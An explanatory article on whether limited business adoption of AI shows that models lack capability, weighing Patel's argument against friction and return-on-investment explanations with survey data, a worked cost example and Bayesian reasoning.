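# The argument that profitable AI capabilities would already be in wide use

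## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, score well on professional examinations and write working software, yet people still do most office work. One explanation is that the models are less able than their test scores suggest. Firms want profit, the argument goes, so if a model could do a bookkeeper's or an editor's work for less than the wage, some firm would already have given it that work and competitors would have followed. This has happened only in limited areas. Critics reply that firms take years to adopt even profitable machines and methods, which would make limited use weak evidence about ability.

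### From shoppers to firms

The inference draws on revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring what people or firms value from what they choose rather than what they say. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, though the name came later. Economists had been explaining purchases by utility, or satisfaction, which nobody can observe, and Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases themselves. A shopper who buys basket x at prices p when a different basket, x′, costs no more (p·x′ ≤ p·x) has shown a preference for x. If the same shopper buys x′ on another day, at prices p′, then x must have cost more than x′ that day (p′·x > p′·x′), or the choices are inconsistent. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, and they can test it using purchase records.

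The same idea applies to firms, with profit in place of satisfaction. A profit-seeking firm chooses the most profitable way of working available to it at current prices. If hauliers keep buying diesel lorries when electric ones are available, an analyst infers that electric lorries are not yet the more profitable choice on the hauliers' routes.

Applying the argument to AI reverses Samuelson's reasoning. Samuelson's observer knows what the shopper could afford and infers what the shopper wants, whereas the observer of AI assumes that the firm wants profit and infers what options it had. If the firm has other aims, has not noticed the option, or is midway through a two-year budget cycle, the observer will still blame the technology. The lorry case also shows that a refusal establishes little on its own. The analyst learns that electric lorries are unprofitable, but the reason may be their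 price or the lack of chargers, and the lorries might be perfectly capable of the journey.

### Patel's argument

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) states the argument bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and argues that AI has brought firms little value outside programming because the models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". Patel calls the common explanation, that every technology takes time to spread, "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. The essay supports its position with two comparisons: AI with human abilities should be easier to take on than a new employee, and AI companies earn a tiny fraction of what knowledge workers earn in wages.

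Patel also applied the inference to past predictions. Seeing Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020 would have made Patel certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It did not, and Patel concluded that the old idea of what such work requires had been too narrow. Patel is treating low revenue as stronger evidence than the tests people once thought sufficient.

The forerunner was an essay on AI timelines that Patel wrote in June of that year for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel wrote that large American companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were "too stodgy". According to the essay, the models mainly lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, as an employee does over months. A model can pick up a user's taste during one session but loses it by the next. Patel compared this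 to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next beginner. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

Patel has since softened the claim about diffusion a little. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Patel repeated that diffusion is cope. Amodei replied with a list of the approvals that a large company needs before it can use a new tool, and Patel granted that these would cause "a slight slowdown". Patel then narrowed the criticism to people who hold that AGI is more or less here and that only diffusion hides it. The claim about learning did not change. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel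 still held that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if all it carries from one session to the next is written notes.

Patel's forecast, however, changed a lot. In December 2025 Patel expected AGI in "the next decade or two" and thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel says this change of mind happened in the preceding three months.

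Patel's diagnosis of present models did not change with the forecast. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. Patel agreed that the missing learning abilities hold down productivity and said that current models are worse than people at almost everything. Patel wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The forecast changed because of a belief that progress in AI research, like progress in mathematics, is easy to measure. On this view, models can train on AI research and become good at it while they remain poor editors, and their research could then produce generally capable systems. An observer could therefore be right that limited use reflects missing capability today and still learn very little from it about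 when that capability will arrive.

### The premises

Patel does not number the steps, but an argument of this kind needs roughly the following.

1. Firms seek profit.
2. A firm would profit from AI that did valuable work for less than the work now costs.
3. Firms would notice such an opportunity and act on it soon.
4. Firms make only limited use of AI.
5. So AI cannot yet do most valuable work: the capability is missing.

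The conclusion in line 5 is stronger than the premises support. If premises 1 to 4 are true, it follows only that no available AI does most valuable work *for less than it now costs*. That could be because the AI does the work badly, or because it does the work well but costs too much to use. The conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that cost is no obstacle. This is easy to believe if cost means the price of running the model, but much harder if it includes connecting the model to the firm's records, checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

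Premise 3 does not specify how soon "soon" is. If it means within a month, the premise is false of nearly every firm. If it means within fifteen years, the premise is probably true but cannot support the argument, because today's models have not existed that long. The argument needs a deadline that real firms can meet and that has already passed for today's models. Premise 4 is also vague, since many firms may use AI (breadth) while each uses it for very little of its work (depth).

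### Three explanations for limited use

This argument can fail at more than one step, so there are three competing explanations for why a firm doesn't use AI.

*Missing capability* is the explanation that the AI cannot do the job well enough. For example, Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the Dwarkesh Podcast, and asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts as a human editor would. In the June 2025 essay for the podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten on this and similar tasks, and Patel continued to pay a person to do the work.

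*Insufficient return* is the explanation that the AI can do the job, but set-up, checking and errors cost more than it saves, or waiting is more profitable. Over dinner, a biologist told Patel and an AI researcher about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agreed but replied that it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

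*Friction* is the explanation that adoption would be profitable, but something inside or around the firm delays it. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A lone developer can start using it immediately. At a large company, lawyers have to review it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, the leadership has to see why it should spend 50 million on it, and somebody has to plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. Amodei says such companies adopt the product many months after individuals and start-ups do. He sells the product and so has reason to blame slow sales on buyers' procedures, but the steps he lists are ordinary.

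The explanations are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, as the transcripts illustrate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought a hundred hours was very little compared with the work a team could put into such a tool. He added that more effort would not yet have been a good use of Patel's time, and that most companies are sensible not to make that kind of investment while models improve so quickly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, guessed that some simple extra training would solve Patel's problem and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. If they are right, the transcripts are an example of insufficient return.

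Patel answers that a human editor needs no training pipeline, so an AI system that needs one lacks a capability the editor has. Much of the disagreement depends on which ability is meant. A trained model can tell macrophages from their lookalikes on one laboratory's slides, but on Patel's account, AI could not pick up that skill from a colleague's few words of advice. Capability here means what an AI system can do to the standard a job requires, given reasonable set-up, and the two sides disagree about how much set-up is reasonable.

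### A strong version and a weak one

Patel's December essay conflates two claims that need different evidence. The strong version is that AI able to replace a whole worker would spread through firms very fast, and since nothing of the sort has spread, it does not exist. The weak version is that if firms do not use today's models for a particular task, the models cannot do it.

Both sides largely accept the strong version's conclusion. Amodei, whose company would gain from the opposite impression, rejected outright the idea that AGI is basically here when he spoke to Patel. He said that if anyone had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", everyone in Washington would know it. A reader who commented on the December essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast wrote that the more reasonable people who expect AGI soon do not claim that it has arrived. The reader thought slow diffusion was a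 fair explanation for something more modest, agents that are useful but still too unreliable to work alone.

That comment also contains a good objection to the weak version. Claude Code took serious engineering, and models are much less useful to a programmer through a chat window. If nobody had built Claude Code or its rivals, an observer would have seen little use of AI in programming and wrongly concluded that the models could not program. The same may be true of other trades where nobody has built an equivalent tool yet. The objection does not apply to the strong version, because an AI able to replace a whole worker should not need a special tool built around it.

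An objection can also defeat the strong version of the argument without affecting the weak one. Amodei thinks that even with a country of geniuses, earning trillions of dollars from it would take perhaps one or two years, conceivably five. If so, AI able to replace workers could exist for a while with little visible effect in most firms, and premise 3 would fail in the case where it seemed most secure. But slow adoption doesn't change Patel's result with transcripts, which came from trying the models on the task and judging the output.

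People can agree about what current models lack and still disagree about their economic value. Patel wrote in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years even if progress stalled completely. Zvi agreed with Patel that nobody had solved continual learning, but still expected the existing models to be transformative. He thought firms would, over time, reorganize work around what the models can do instead of looking for AI to fill jobs designed for people.

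### Why forecasters care

If missing capability explains most of the limited use, then economic transformation depends on further research, and business adoption is a fair measure of how far that research has come. If friction explains it, adoption understates that progress, and large economic effects could follow without better models. If the explanation is insufficient return, either a better model or a cheaper way of installing the current one could make adoption profitable.

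Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, separates the invention of AGI from its spread. He gave a 25% chance that AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, would arrive by 2027. He calls the time from its arrival until AI does half of those jobs the diffusion gap. A reader multiplied Alexander's odds for the two stages, 25% each, and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge-work positions by 2030.

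Forecasters have not settled the matter since. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between models' performance on clean tasks and on messy real ones among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. In late November, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil puts at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

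## Is business adoption of AI in fact slow?

Premise 4 of the argument is that firms make only limited use of AI. Estimates for late 2025 range from 18% of American firms to 88% of organisations, so both sides of the debate can cite figures that support them. The estimates differ mostly because researchers defined use differently and surveyed different groups.

### What four surveys measured

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses, about 20,000 of which answer each fortnightly round. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then began asking about use "in any business function". In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms answered yes to this broader question, according to the Census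 Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure had been between 17% and 20% since December. TechInformed, reporting on a July paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% for the second quarter.

In *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives ticked whether their firm currently used text generation with language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or something else. Firms counted as AI users if they ticked at least one, and 69% did. Only 41% ticked text generation, the use that the argument about language models mostly concerns.

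*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives at the end of 2025, and more than half said their companies had invested in AI that year. A ChatGPT subscription counts as investment, Baslandze and colleagues explain in *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary of the same research, and most of the spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. The median firm in the sample has 118 employees, and the median AI budget planned for 2026 is $35,000. A firm with both would spend about $300 per employee.

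The fourth estimate comes from workers. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64 on how many days last week they used generative AI for their job. They also ask how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. The brackets give a lower and an upper bound on each person's assisted hours, and Bick and colleagues report the midpoint, counting non-users as zero. Someone who works 40 hours and uses a chatbot for 15 minutes to an hour every day has somewhere between 1.25 and 5 assisted hours, so the midpoint is about 8% of the week. Across all workers, users or not, the share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to the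 FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 88%

The wording of a survey question alone can nearly double the measured rate of AI use. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, compared responses from the last months of the old Census question with those from the first months of the new one. In September 2025, 10% of firms reported using AI in producing goods or services. In November, 17.3% reported using it in some business function. A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write its advertisements would answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

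Measured adoption also depends on whether we count firms equally or weight them by employment. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten workers each and one factory with a thousand, and only the factory uses AI. Adoption is 10% if we count firms and 92% if we weight them by employment. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms but have 56% of employment, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. These firms are also the most likely to use AI, and 37% of them did in the Census figures for spring 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting the Census answers by employment raised adoption from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26.

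Allen thinks differences in who is sampled and what is counted are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree, but they can't be the only one. The American part of the executives' survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gives an employment-weighted rate of 78%, against 32% for the Census with the same kind of weighting in the same season. Something else must explain that 46-point gap. People probably remember more uses when ticking items on a list of seven than when answering a single yes-or-no question, and the list also captures firms that have robots but no chatbot. The Atlanta survey's rate for language models alone is 54%. Allen adds that firms may have learned to read the Census question as asking about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel some pressure to say they use AI.

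Surveying workers instead of managers changes the measured adoption rate less than one might expect. In November 2025, 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for work, while 54% worked at firms that used language models. The second number should be higher because a firm counts as a user even if most of its staff never use the tool. Managers could underestimate use because some employees use chatbots without telling anyone, but Allen doubts that this is still a major cause of the differences. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' reports in Denmark closely matched those of firms.

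Estimates of AI adoption can depend more on the sample than on anything else, as the figures for small American businesses show. Fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees told the Census Bureau in spring that they used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found 46% among small businesses, according to TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth*. Goldman Sachs found 86% in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but it surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for entrepreneurs, who are not typical of small business owners. The 88% at the top of the range comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which counts an organisation if it uses AI in at least one function. The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen says.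 The executives' survey is better read as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

### Breadth and depth

None of these percentages measures how much work the AI does. Most of the surveys above would count the accounting firm KPMG and a plumber who asks ChatGPT to word an invoice as one AI-using firm each. In 2025 KPMG gave 200,000 pages of its records of past software migrations to an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, uses the case to argue that researchers should count applications of AI instead of firms.

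Where researchers have measured how heavily AI is used, they have found light use. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) looks at individual job tasks. Among the workers who do a given task, the share who use AI for it is at least a fifth for more than 40% of tasks, but at least half for fewer than 3%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them did not use it at all.

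Agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, are less widely used than chatbots. In McKinsey's 2026 figures, cited in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Even among Goldman Sachs's keen graduates, only 18% of those who use AI use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Nearly three quarters of the AI users in that survey pay nothing or less than $100 a month for their tools.

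However, firms that have already bought AI are rapidly increasing their use of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations, and measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that make up a model's text. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organisations that had signed up by the start of that period, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using the product more. All the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors, and tokens are a poor measure of work, since longer answers raise the count even if nobody delegates anything new. Still, almost fourfold growth in nine months is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms buy AI, find it disappointing and stop using it.

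According to the people who run these firms, using AI has had very little effect so far. Of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, more than 90% reported no effect of AI on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The average estimated gain in productivity was 0.29% over the three years. The financial executives gave a higher figure, estimating that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone. But when Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from the same executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and headcount, they got about 0.6%.

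Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delay, because a firm may work better for some time before it sells more. Executives may also overrate a purchase they approved. Either way, these reports are better evidence about how deeply firms use AI than about what AI can do. For much of the three years, the available models were far weaker than today's, and a tool that helps with a few percent of working hours could not have changed sales per employee much even if it were excellent. Workers also report a small effect, estimating that AI saves 2.2% of all working hours.

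Companies that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 gave reasons that offer some support for Patel. The most common, cited by 42%, was that the technology was too immature. Another 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it, which sounds more like friction. These are executives' opinions of a technology they had not bought, so the 42% may reflect its reputation as much as its performance.

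### The pause of late 2025

In November 2025 adoption seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported several signs of this. On the old Census question, the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had slipped by a percentage point to 11%, with sharp falls at the largest businesses. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, daily use at work had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. At Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, the share of customers paying for AI rose sharply to 40% in early 2025 and then leveled off.

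Some of the pause reflects which months were compared. The daily-use figures were for August 2024 and August 2025. Allen compared November with November in the same survey and found that daily use had grown by about a third, to 12%. The November round also recorded the fastest quarterly growth in use at work since the survey began. Nobody can tell from the Census series what happened next, because the bureau changed its question that same month, so any comparison between the 10% of September and the 20% of the following May mixes real growth with the effect of the new wording.

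AI adoption continued to grow in 2026, though the pace varied by measure. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI by September, and growth in the share paying Anthropic accelerated sharply early in the year. This measure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 35% in November 2025 to 39% in the second quarter of 2026. A Gallup poll of nearly 24,000 employees in February found that half used AI at work and 13% used it daily, a record, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

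Growth was more modest among firms in general. The Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December and May at firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly at smaller firms, which are the great majority. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and six months later about that many were. If large numbers of firms had wanted AI but been unable to get it running, use should have fallen short of expectations. The match suggests that most firms without AI had no plans to use it soon, though it doesn't show whether they had good reasons.

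### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

The best-known number in this debate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Aditya Challapally and colleagues wrote the report at Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The press soon turned the finding into the claim that 95% of company pilots had failed.

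Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed. This is a reasonable way to gather stories about what goes wrong but a poor basis for a percentage, since conference-goers are not a random sample and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three.

The report defined success strictly. It counted an implementation of a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives had noted a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone twenty minutes a day could easily count as a failure if no one tracked the result.

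Critics have objected most to the denominator of the 95% figure, which includes organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such specialised tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. The failure rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 75%. According to the same report, nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for their jobs, often without an official subscription.

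The report's explanation deserves more attention than its headline figure. It says the main obstacle is that most of the systems do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time, which is very close to Patel's complaint about continual learning. The group works on agents, so it has a reason to favour that explanation, but the explanation is at least based on conversations with people who had tried the tools. Yotzov and colleagues found, in a far better sample, that 89% of executives see no effect on productivity. That sounds similar to the 95%, but it covers all firms, including those that hardly use AI, so it is not a failure rate for pilots either.

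### Computers and the internet

Whether any of this is slow depends on the comparison. Bick, Blandin and Deming compare generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from the year each first reached a mass market (1981 for the PC, with the IBM PC; 1995 for the internet; and 2022 for generative AI, with ChatGPT). People took up generative AI at work about as fast as they had the PC. Counting use at home as well, they took it up faster than either earlier technology. Nearly 40% of working-age Americans were using it within two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and for the PC after three.

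The comparison with PCs somewhat favors AI. An office that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, make room for it and teach someone to use it. Anyone who wanted to try ChatGPT already had a computer and an internet connection, and could start for free. We should expect something free that runs on existing machines to spread faster than the machines did. The comparison also counts users, not hours of use, so it doesn't measure how heavily people use either technology.

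Adoption is fast in the sense that a large share of workers tried AI and kept using it within about three years, but slow in the sense that AI still assists with only about one working hour in sixteen. Patel's argument depends on the second sense, because a model that could do most of an employee's work would surely be used for more than a sixteenth of the employee's week. Premise 4 is true by that measure, although the share of hours assisted rose by about half in under two years. AI would assist with half of all working hours after thirty years or more if that share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or after about eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The data so far cover too short a period and are too noisy to show which path adoption is following.

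## What can be inferred when a firm does not adopt?

A firm may make little use of AI because the capability is missing, the return is too small, or friction prevents adoption. An outsider sees only the low use and can't tell from that alone which explanation is right. What the outsider can infer depends on the calculation a profit-seeking firm would do before adopting.

### When adoption pays

A firm that hands a task to a model saves the labour cost of that task each year. In return it has to pay for the model, for people to check the output, and for the mistakes they miss:

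*yearly saving = labour cost − model cost − checking and error cost*

Before it saves anything, the firm has to pay the integration cost, the one-off cost of connecting the model to its data, software, permissions and routines. If we ignore discounting, and so count a dollar saved in three years as worth a dollar today, adoption pays when

*yearly saving × years of use > integration cost*

Suppose an insurance broker's staff spend $60,000 worth of time a year summarising claims. A model could do this for $3,000 a year, plus $25,000 for checking its summaries and fixing its errors. The broker would save $32,000 a year, or $96,000 over the three years it expects the set-up to last. But integration would cost $100,000, so the broker turns the model down because adopting it would lose $4,000.

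The broker in this example turns down a model that writes usable summaries for a twentieth of what the staff cost. The refusal doesn't show that the summaries are bad, though someone who compared only those two prices might conclude that it does. The decision is close enough that details unrelated to the model could reverse it. The broker would gain $28,000 if the set-up lasted four years instead of three, or $92,000 if a second office had the same workload and could share the integration. Such sharing may partly explain why large firms use AI more than small ones.

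A more capable model would help the broker mainly by reducing the cost of checking. If a more reliable model cut the checking and error cost to $10,000, the broker would save $47,000 a year and come out $41,000 ahead. A cheaper model would help much less. Even a free one would leave the broker only $5,000 ahead, because most of the running cost is paying people to check the work.

One could attribute the broker's refusal to insufficient return, but one could also fairly call it a shortage of capability, because the model meets the required standard only with $25,000 of human help. An outsider can infer only that the total costs exceeded the saving, assuming the broker did the calculation at all. The outsider can't tell which cost was too high, or whether the model fell short by a little or a lot.

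### The option to wait

Even with the more reliable model, the broker might gain more by waiting until next year to adopt AI. Suppose a software supplier will release a ready-made connector, so that integration will cost $50,000 next year. If the broker waits, it will have two years of use instead of three. It will save $94,000 and pay $50,000, for a gain of $44,000, which is $3,000 more than it would gain by adopting now.

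| | Today's model, adopt now | More reliable model, adopt now | More reliable model, adopt next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per year | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Model cost per year | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Checking and error cost per year | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly saving | $32,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| Years of use | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Integration cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
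| Net gain | −$4,000 | $41,000 | $44,000 |

A firm gains by waiting a year if the integration cost will fall by more than the saving it gives up in that year. Here the cost falls by $50,000 and the firm gives up $47,000, so it is right to wait, even though an observer would see it leaving a capable and profitable model unused.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that buyers deciding whether to adopt a technology are strongly influenced by how soon they expect it to improve and how much they expect the improvements to matter. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

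Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, derived a rule that a firm should stop waiting and buy once the best available technology is better than its own by more than a certain threshold. They also argued that the threshold is higher when technology is changing faster, but Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof. Even if the claim is right, fast progress need not reduce adoption overall, because it also widens the gap between what the firm has and what it could buy.

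AI can improve substantially while a firm is still deciding whether to adopt it. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can reliably perform has doubled about every four months since 2023, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Creates New Bottlenecks as Progress Outpaces Business Adaptation*. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, which is about as long as a large company might take to plan and approve a project.

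A better model next year is a reason to wait only if the work of integrating today's model would be wasted. If the broker can swap the new model into the same connections, it loses nothing by starting now. But if much of the $100,000 would pay for working around the current model's weaknesses, the next model may make that work pointless. Zvi's view that more effort on Patel's transcripts would have been premature rests on similar reasoning.

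The option to wait is a good explanation for postponing a large project by a year or two, but not for using almost no AI since 2022. For the broker to gain by waiting a second year, the integration cost would have to fall by another $47,000, to under $3,000. A firm also has little to gain by putting off a chatbot subscription that needs no integration and that it can cancel the next month.

### How much should slow adoption change our minds?

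Since several causes can produce the same refusal, low use can only make missing capability more or less probable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of slow adoption if AI is capable ÷ chance of slow adoption if it is not)*

Suppose we start from even odds that AI can do most valuable work. If it can't, slow adoption is very likely, say 95%. The other 5% allows for firms that push AI into work it does badly. For example, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a data scientist at the payments company Block, who wrote that the company had forced AI on everyone while she saw very limited productivity gains.

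The hardest number to estimate is the chance that adoption would be slow even if the AI were capable. Someone who thinks profitable technology spreads quickly might put it at 20%, which lowers the probability that AI is capable from 50% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. Someone who thinks firms are slow to adopt almost anything might put it at 80%, which lowers the probability only to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same Census figures and disagree about how strong the evidence against capable AI is.

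They can also disagree because they started with different levels of confidence. Someone who was 90% sure that AI was capable, perhaps because of its test scores, would still be 65% sure after applying the 20% figure and 88% sure after applying the 80% figure. Direct trials, like Patel's with transcripts, don't depend on how fast firms adopt AI, but each covers only one task.

Firms that are slow to adopt AI probably share their reasons for delay, so each additional slow firm adds less evidence than the first. If nobody has built a good AI tool for insurance brokers, twenty brokers will all be slow for that reason, and the twentieth adds almost nothing to what we learned from the first. Treating the twenty as independent would greatly overstate the evidence against capable AI. Suppose each had an 80% chance of being slow with capable AI and a 95% chance with incapable AI. An observer who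 started at even odds and multiplied them by 0.80/0.95 twenty times would give capability a probability of about 3%. Twenty firms in twenty different trades would be better evidence, since they are less likely to be waiting for the same thing.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how long the capability has existed. Suppose capable AI has a constant monthly chance of coming into wide use, and a 50% chance of doing so within three years. Six months after the capability appears, there is still an 89% chance that firms make little use of it, so an observer who initially gave a 50% probability that AI was capable should lower it only to 48% on seeing little use. If use is still low, the probability should be about 34% after three years and about 9% after ten.

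Even this calculation overstates how much we can learn in the early months, because it assumes that firms start adopting at full speed on the first day, when large companies would still be putting the product through legal and security review. We can therefore learn very little from adoption data about how good a model released last month is. The data are better evidence about older claims. If someone claimed in 2023 that the models of that year could already do most office work, more than three years of limited use count against that claim, although they don't count much against a similar claim about a model from this autumn. Low use would become stronger evidence about capability if progress stopped, because firms would then have time to catch up with a fixed set of models.

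### How long would capable AI take to spread?

The strength of Patel's inference therefore depends on how long a capability is expected to take to come into wide use. Estimates range from a year or two to several decades. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses" to take a year or two to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026) estimates the length of the diffusion gap, the time from the arrival of AGI until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. The gap includes the time needed to release the system, get it past regulators and train it for particular uses. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He gives no 75% estimate because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

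Alexander bases the ten-year figure on a rough comparison with personal computers, which he estimates took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that because AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure, and he describes the result as a naive median.

Alexander argues that the gap could be shorter because AI of this kind could install itself. Companies that adopted computers had to hire IT staff and security experts and buy specialist software, but AGI could do that work and also plan the employees' training. This would remove most of the $100,000 integration cost in the broker's calculation. He also argues that regulation could make the gap longer, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he puts on more than ten years. He is fairly optimistic even about regulation. He estimates that it has delayed the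 robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to prove itself in jobs that need no government approval and then win permission for others.

By Bayes' rule, if there is a 75% chance that AGI would still be doing less than half of knowledge work after three years, seeing this should lower the probability that AGI exists only from 50% to about 44%. Seeing the same after ten years should lower it to about 34%. So someone who accepts Alexander's estimates can't infer much from a few years of low use.

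However, the estimates do not apply directly to today's models, which Alexander does not consider AGI. A model that helps with a fifth of a job can't install itself, so it may spread more slowly than AGI would. But adopting it also requires less change from the firm, which does not have to reorganise a department or decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies build products with it; people and firms decide to use those products; and organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own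 speed limit, so a breakthrough at one does not remove the delays at the others.

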